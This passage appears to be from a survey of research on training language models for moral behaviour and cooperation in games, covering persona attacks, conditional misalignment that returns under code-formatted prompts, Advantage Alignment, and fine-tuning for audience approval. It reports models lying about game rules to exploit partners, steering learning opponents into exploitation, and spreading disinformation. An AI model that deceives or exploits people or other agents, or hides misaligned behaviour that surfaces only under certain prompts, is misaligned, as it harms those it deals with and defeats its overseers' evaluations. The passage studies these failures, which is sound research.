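Fictional characters remained the most effective kind of persona. In the first experiment, playing one raised Gemma 27B's score from 0.032 to 0.125 even after training on reasoning. Training did not protect Gemma 9B, which scored 0.246 with this persona before training and 0.288 after. In the larger test, Gemma 27B resisted a generic character almost completely but was much more vulnerable to well-known characters that had not appeared in training.

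Training with either moral reward also lowered Gemma 27B's accuracy from 78.0 to 66.5 per cent on a benchmark of judgements about whether actions are wrong or excuses reasonable. Personas reduced the trained versions' accuracy by about 2.6 points less than the untrained model's, so the untrained model was still more accurate with or without a persona. The smaller models showed no comparable loss from training when tested without a persona.

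Adding an activation direction to the model could reproduce much of the benefit without further training. Singh computed the direction from the morally trained Gemma 27B and added it to the untrained model's activations at layer 21. This reduced the personas' average effect from 0.173 to 0.054, but recovered only 29 per cent of the protection that training gave against fictional characters. A safety instruction in the prompt worked less well, reducing the effect of a fictional character by 1 to 14 per cent in Gemma 27B and usually increasing it in the smaller models.

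#### Can the judge be trusted?

Singh did not check Claude's scores for moral reasoning against human judgments, so the trained model may have learned what Claude considers good moral reasoning, including its style, rather than what people would. A single research group produced the action scores in the stories and did not measure how well its annotators agreed. This affects the scores themselves more than comparisons between models.

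A reasoning reward can also fail because the judge gives nearly the same score to every answer. Scores for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a standard deviation of only 0.01, which left training with almost nothing to reinforce. The deviation was 0.04 for the 9B model and 0.05 for the 27B model. As the deviation grew, the reasoning reward did better relative to the action reward. Singh takes this as a sign that small models may learn to talk about ethics without acting on it. But the pattern comes from only three models, and Singh credits the figures for the smallest to Tennant and colleagues, even though Singh was the one who added the reasoning reward.

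Singh used the personas with stories and benchmark questions but did not report matches that included them, so these results do not show how robust the models' play became. A model could choose the honest action in a story about corruption and still defect in a game when told to act as a ruthless competitor. Testing this would require measuring the model's fingerprint with and without the persona.

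### Training on dilemmas instead of games

*MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) used moral dilemmas instead of games for training. An and Du started with 680 existing dilemmas with two options each, such as whether to help a terminally ill parent die. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned about each one from a utilitarian, a deontological and a virtue-ethics perspective, and its choices became the labels. In virtue ethics, the right choice is what a person of good character would do. An and Du kept 171 dilemmas on which the choices differed between perspectives, using 119 for training and 50 for testing.

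They trained a separate version of Qwen3-4B-Base for each perspective. Each model first learned the answer format from examples, then went through reinforcement learning that compared four answers to the same dilemma. A choice that matched the label scored 3 points, a choice that didn't scored −1, and an unclear answer scored −3. The model could earn up to 2 more points for using words typical of the perspective, so a choice that didn't match the label could score at most 1, which was still less than a matching choice with no bonus.

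The test prompts didn't mention any moral theory. These are the alignment scores on the 50 unseen dilemmas:

| Perspective | Before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

Two of the three perspectives therefore carried over to new dilemmas. The model already leaned towards virtue ethics before training, and trying to strengthen that leaning lowered the score.

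The scores look like percentages of correct choices, but they are not. If s is the share of a perspective's labelled choices that the model makes, its alignment score is

exp(s/τ) / Σ exp(s′/τ),

where the sum covers all three perspectives and τ controls how much the formula magnifies differences. With τ = 0.1, a model that made 80 per cent of the utilitarian choices and 40 per cent of each of the others would score 0.965. The improvement from 0.207 to 0.964 is large, but it doesn't mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer 96 per cent of the time.

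The researchers also picked the best score on the test dilemmas, which favours the method when scores fluctuate. This matters little for the utilitarian version, which scored highest at the end of training, after 150 steps. The deontological version peaked at step 75 and then declined.

These dilemmas were new to the model, but they came from the same collection and had the same format as the training examples. An and Du's objection to the matrix games therefore also applies to their own test, though less strongly because the dilemmas vary more in content. The study also doesn't show whether the utilitarian version would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff.

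### When a corrected tendency comes back

A model may pass every test after a correction and still show the old behaviour in response to particular prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this for emergent misalignment in *Conditional misalignment*. When developers train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, it can start to lie or give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects.

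The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Harmful answers to the standard test questions almost disappeared. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python code, which resembled the original training, the rate of harmful answers was 0.41 per cent, about ten times the rate without that request. A model without this additional training gave no harmful answers. The correction mostly worked in this case, since the absolute rate was very low.

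Mixing good and bad examples in training left a much bigger problem. GPT-4o trained on 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation gave harmful answers to 22.3 per cent of questions in the code format. In the ordinary format, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. A developer who tested only in the ordinary format would have concluded that the harmless examples had prevented the problem.

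The prompts that bring a behaviour back can also be hard to guess. In another experiment, the researchers used an instruction during training to explain away an unwanted persona. After training, the persona rarely appeared without an instruction, but it returned in response to the training instruction, similar instructions and even some with the opposite meaning.

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues, who gave safety training based on human feedback to models that had learned to cheat on tasks. The models' misaligned behaviour disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of it remained in some tests where they acted as agents.

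### Testing whether selfish play is gone

Tennant and colleagues' unlearning experiment used the iterated prisoner's dilemma in both the selfish and moral phases. The prompts therefore gave the model no obvious cue for when to play each way, so it seems less likely to have learned a hidden condition like those in the code experiments. The risk would be greater if, for example, a model learned to maximise payoffs while trading in a market and its developer tried to correct this with ordinary conversations about fairness. The model could learn to be fair in conversation but stay selfish in the market.

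This is hard to detect from average cooperation rates. Suppose that a corrected model cooperates 99 per cent of the time with ordinary prompts and 20 per cent with prompts that resemble its selfish training. If one test prompt in 50 resembles that training, the average is still 97.4 per cent. Evaluations have to report the rates for the two kinds of prompt separately, along with the four probabilities of the fingerprint, since the old behaviour may return only after a partner defects.

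It would be useful to compare the corrected model with a copy that never had the selfish training. If the corrected model defects more than the copy when a prompt repeats the wording, labels or setting of that training, some of the selfish tendency remains. If the two play alike, the tendency is gone in the contexts tested but could return in others.

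## Reinforcement learning for payoff, and training that rewards reciprocity

When copies of a language model play each other and each learns to maximise its own points, they usually end up greedy. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), small open models from three companies did so in all three games used. The researchers then tried a modified training method, Advantage Alignment, which in most runs produced models that cooperate with each other and stop cooperating with partners who don't. New opponents trained against one of these models learned to cooperate with it, while similar opponents learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from OpenAI.

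### Greedy play in three games

Piche and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The only reward was the points from the game, without the moral reward described in the previous section. Every match lasted ten rounds.

The first game was the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The prompt called the moves A and B and didn't name the game.

The second game, Trust-and-Split, adds messages and private information. Each round has ten coins, and each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the program divides the coins in proportion to the requests. The program then reveals both hands and both requests.

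Two honest players who always give all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand average 50 points each per round. If both always ask for all ten, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so they average 27.5. The player with the losing hand is tempted to ask for ten coins instead of none, which earns that player 5 more points and lowers the partner's score by 50.

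In the third game, Split No-Comm, the players divide hats, books and balls without exchanging messages, and each can see what the items are worth to the other. Under the game's rules, full cooperation averages 127.5 points a round and mutual greed averages 82.5.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, every model's average reward ended up at the greedy level in every game. The Qwen models did better than that for a while in the two splitting games before falling back to it, whereas Llama and Gemma started low and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

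Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, got the same result with Gemma 2 2B. Two copies of the model, each trained with its own points as the reward, each earned 1.00 a round in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for mutual defection.

### Why ordinary training ends there

Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. A move's reward includes points from later rounds, so a learner can discover that a partner retaliates. But the update doesn't account for how the learner's moves change what the partner learns.

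Suppose both copies cooperate 80 per cent of the time, whatever the other does. Defecting then earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 points a round and cooperating earns 2.4, so both learn to defect more often. As they do, both options earn fewer points, but defecting still earns more than cooperating, so they continue until both always defect. Each learner has taught the other to defect, but its own update doesn't account for the points it loses as a result.

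By contrast, when the partner already plays something like tit-for-tat, cooperation earns more than defection over a long enough match, and an ordinary learner can learn this.

### How Advantage Alignment works

Advantage Alignment changes how much credit each move receives. In ordinary training, the credit for a move in round t is its advantage, meaning how many more points the player earned from that round onwards than expected. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

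credit(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over all earlier rounds k < t.

The symbols are:

- A₁(t), the learner's own advantage in round t
- A₂(t), the partner's advantage in the same round
- γ, a discount factor slightly below 1, which gives recent rounds more weight
- β, the strength of the added term; at 0, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning

The sum is a record of how well the match has gone for the learner so far. Its sign decides whether the learner should help or hurt its partner:

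| | Move that helps the partner | Move that hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Match has gone well | More likely | Less likely |
| Match has gone badly | Less likely | More likely |

Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and the learner had an advantage of +1 in each of the first two rounds. Its record in round 3 is then 0.81 + 0.9 = 1.71. In that round it cooperates, which is slightly worse for itself (A₁ = −0.5) but much better for its partner (A₂ = +2). The added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 1.71, or about 1.54, so the total credit is −0.5 + 1.54 = +1.04. This positive credit makes cooperating more likely, while ordinary training would use a credit of −0.5 and make it less likely.

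If the first two advantages had been −1 instead, the added term would be −1.54 and the total −2.04, so training would discourage cooperation more strongly than it would without the term. Defecting at that point, with A₁ = +0.5 and A₂ = −2, would receive a total of +2.04.

The record can also be good because the learner has just defected while its partner cooperated (DC). The added term then favours cooperating next, as tit-for-tat does.

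#### Where the added term comes from

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) derived the rule in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* by assuming that the partner learns to maximise its own return and chooses an action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return it expects from that action.

If the partner's action in round k was good for the learner, the learner benefits when the partner repeats it. Under the second assumption, the learner can encourage this by raising the partner's payoff from that action, so it should treat the partner well in the rounds that follow. If the action was bad for the learner, it should lower that payoff instead. The sum in the formula adds up these effects over all earlier rounds.

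Duque and colleagues also proved that the added term vanishes when the players are in a Nash equilibrium. This keeps a cooperative equilibrium stable, but it also means the term does not move players away from permanent mutual defection, which is an equilibrium too. In their experiments with small neural networks on the prisoner's dilemma, the networks' probabilities of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round closely resembled those of tit-for-tat.

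### Adapting it to language models

A language model's points vary a lot from match to match, and much of that variation is luck. In Trust-and-Split, a player with the winning hand will earn more however it plays. Piche and colleagues therefore ran several matches with the same hands and compared each result with the average of the others in its group. This group baseline removes the luck of the deal without needing a second network to predict returns.

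They also saved earlier versions of each agent in a buffer. In half of the matches, the learner played one of these instead of its current version, so that it wouldn't adapt only to its most recent behavior.

The next table shows the average points per round when agents played copies of themselves, with each part of the method removed in turn. Each result comes from three training runs of Qwen 2.5 7B, except the last two rows, which follow from the rules of the games.

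| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the added term (β = 0) | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Mutual greed | 1.00 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Full cooperation | 3.00 | 127.5 | 50.0 |

Only the added term was necessary in all three games. The buffer made a large difference in Split No-Comm but no clear difference in Trust-and-Split, and the group baseline showed the opposite pattern.

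The figure of 2.96 also suggests that the agents kept cooperating to the end, because two players who cooperated for nine rounds and both defected in the tenth would average 2.8.

### Play against cooperators and defectors

The researchers then trained eight agents for each game and paired them with partners that always cooperate or always act greedily. In Trust-and-Split, where a fixed program can't hold a conversation, the partners were models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The greedy ones had learned from their own points and the cooperative ones from both players' points added together. These are the average points per round, with the first-named player's points first:

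| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment against itself | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment against a cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment against a greedy player | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator against a greedy player | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

The last row shows the weakness of rewarding total points, as the utilitarian reward in the previous section does. Models trained that way scored 49.9 points with each other in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum, but a greedy partner took most of the gains. The Advantage Alignment agents lost only a little to greedy players, roughly what they would lose by cooperating in the opening round.

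They also took advantage of unconditional cooperators, but failed training runs may explain much of this. In each of the two splitting games, two of the eight agents turned greedy. If those two played like the greedy players in the table, the other six would have averaged about 43 points to the cooperator's 44 in Trust-and-Split, which isn't exploitation. In Split No-Comm, they would have averaged about 131 to the cooperator's 114, so some exploitation would remain. By the same calculation, the six successful agents reached about 93 per cent of the maximum in both games when they played against themselves.

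#### Is it the tit-for-tat fingerprint?

Piche and colleagues report points and sample matches for their language models but not the four probabilities. Grim trigger would earn about as many points as tit-for-tat against these partners, but the sample matches favour tit-for-tat. In one prisoner's dilemma, the agent defected after its partner did and cooperated again as soon as its partner did.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prompt can achieve much the same result as training. An untrained Qwen model told to play tit-for-tat roughly did so. Training was more useful in the two splitting games, where the model has to work out what counts as cooperating before it can reciprocate. Similar instructions didn't produce robust cooperation in those games.

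### Training an opponent to exploit a fixed model

A model can do well against a few fixed partners and still have a weakness that a cleverer opponent could find. To look for one, the researchers froze a model and trained a new Qwen agent to earn as many points as possible against it in Trust-and-Split.

The learner did badly against GPT-OSS-120B at first but began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS accepted this. In the published example, its reasoning worked through the arithmetic without mentioning that the learner might be lying. A learner also learned to exploit GPT-5 nano, though cost limited that test to one run.

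Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner learned to cooperate instead. One would expect this with a partner that reciprocates, because greedy play provokes retaliation and earns less over the match.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-OSS, which ran with low reasoning effort and had no training on this game, whereas the Advantage Alignment agent was trained only on it. With more reasoning, or a warning that partners may lie, GPT-OSS might have noticed that scissors don't beat rock.

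#### Does learned exploitation carry over to other partners?

Bargaining experiments suggest that it does, at least partly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy products from a fixed seller that was a copy of the original model. The reward for a sale was

(budget − price) / (budget − cost),

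the buyer's share of the possible gain. The trained buyer averaged 0.77 with this seller, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, which the buyer had never met in training, the averages were 0.41 and 0.18.

The trained buyer kept its lead over GPT-5.4 with the new seller, but it closed only 75 per cent of the possible deals, while GPT-5.4 closed 91 per cent. That was still more than the untrained Qwen buyer, which closed 60.5 per cent with this seller. The price only divides the gain from a sale, so both sides lost out whenever a possible deal failed, and the trained buyer left more of the possible gains unrealised than GPT-5.4 did.

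In another experiment, the tactics a seller learned seem to have worked better against one family of models than another. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained Gemma 4 models as sellers against two GPT buyers, then tested them against two buyers not used in training, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. One version of the smallest seller, trained at a high learning rate, improved by 0.05 on average, on a scale from −0.3 to 1. But it scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against Claude, while the gap for other versions was between 0.03 and 0.08. The test included only one buyer from each company, so the larger gap could also be due to peculiarities of those two models.

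### How far the method reaches

The successful agents all came from the Qwen 2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B in Trust-and-Split, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and the model's answers became malformed. They hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so tuning may fix this. The agents in the failed Qwen runs also developed faults in their language, which suggests unstable training more than good reasons to turn greedy.

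The strength β also needs tuning for each game. Agents become greedy if it is too low, and if it is too high they can increase the added term by doing badly themselves, because a negative record multiplied by a partner's negative advantage is positive.

The method also needs the partner's advantages, and therefore its payoffs, but only during training. A developer training copies of one model has this information, but a company training its agent against a competitor's agent usually wouldn't.

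All three games have two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for larger groups, which multiplies the learner's record by the sum of everyone else's advantages. This makes reciprocity harder to direct at individual players, because if one player exploits the learner, the bad record also counts against those who cooperated.

Each agent also trained on a single game. Its reciprocity clearly extends to unfamiliar partners, but the researchers don't report whether it extends to unfamiliar games.

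#### Cooperation from varied partners

Changing the training partners may be a simpler way to get cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning without an added term. Their learners played half of their prisoner's dilemmas against each other and half against fixed players with randomly chosen fingerprints, and ended up cooperating. Learners that played only each other ended up defecting, and so did learners that were told what kind of partner they had.

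The proposed explanation has three steps:

1. A learner that meets many unknown partners has to work out during the match how each one plays, and adapt.
2. A player that adapts is open to extortion, because a partner can reward it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share.
3. When two learners both try this on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

Each step worked as predicted when tested separately, but the tests used small networks trained from scratch on the game, not language models.

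Their result doesn't necessarily conflict with the β = 0 row of the earlier table, where agents played past versions of themselves half the time and still turned greedy. Past versions of a model that is becoming greedy aren't very varied. Nobody seems to have trained language models against a wide range of random fingerprints to see whether that would be enough.

### Steering a partner that is still learning

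The Advantage Alignment agent was frozen when the new opponent trained against it. A model that keeps learning from its matches has another weakness, because a partner can influence what it learns. Garcia Segura and colleagues showed this with a method called ShapeLLM, using two copies of Gemma 2 2B.

One copy was an ordinary learner that updated its weights after every 20-round match. The other, the shaper, updated only after five matches and was trained to maximise its total points across all five. It also saw a running count of how often each of the four outcomes had occurred. It could therefore learn to give up points in one match if that made its partner easier to exploit in the next.

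The results below are average points per round after training. The prisoner's dilemma paid 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper ended up defecting almost every time while its partner almost always cooperated, although the partner could have earned 1 point a round by defecting. The shaper cut its own cooperation sharply at first, held it steady for a while to keep the partner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further. The partner may have kept cooperating partly because a model that nearly always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it has little chance to learn that defecting earns more.

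In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hunting hares, but every pair with a shaper learned to hunt stags. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 led both players to cooperate nearly all the time. Rewarding the shaper with both players' total points didn't work, because the shaper ended up cooperating with a partner that defected.

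In a control experiment, an ordinary learner that saw the counts of past outcomes still ended in mutual defection, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the exploitation. But the control was inexact, because its counts restarted with every match while the shaper's carried over. The study also covers only one small model that answers with a single letter. Open questions include whether a model could steer a larger one, whether it could steer through conversation, and whether an Advantage Alignment agent that was still learning would resist a shaper.

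### Training models to win an audience

The learner that lied about rock, paper and scissors had no instruction to deceive anyone, but it found that lying increased its payoff. El and Zou (2025) looked for similar side effects in *Moloch's Bargain*, where models compete for customers, voters and readers.

Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 people, who each chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the version that the majority preferred. A second method also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both versions. This is supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, but it also favours whatever succeeds with the audience.

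GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. This is how often it found them, in per cent, with the results of the two training methods side by side:

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9 | 1.4, 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4, 2.6 |
| Populism in elections | 26.7 | 30.0, 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5, 25.0 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.0, 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4, 6.4 |
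| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.6 | 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2, 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.0, 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6, 5.5 |

The problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which became less common. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

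The most striking figure in the abstract is a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, which reflects Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The abstract also pairs some gains and harms that came from different models or methods. For example, it lists Llama's 4.9-point gain in vote share alongside Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

It's also unclear how much of the harm results from the model becoming more persuasive. Qwen's sales pitches barely improved, with a win rate of at most 50.5 per cent against the original model, yet misrepresentation rose by 40 to 57 per cent. Fine-tuning a model on its own writing might cause some of this increase, whichever version the audience prefers. Training on randomly chosen versions would show how much.

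Some of the harms also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies, populism and misrepresentation still rose, but on average election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The gains in persuasion are better established. Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 56 per cent of choices.
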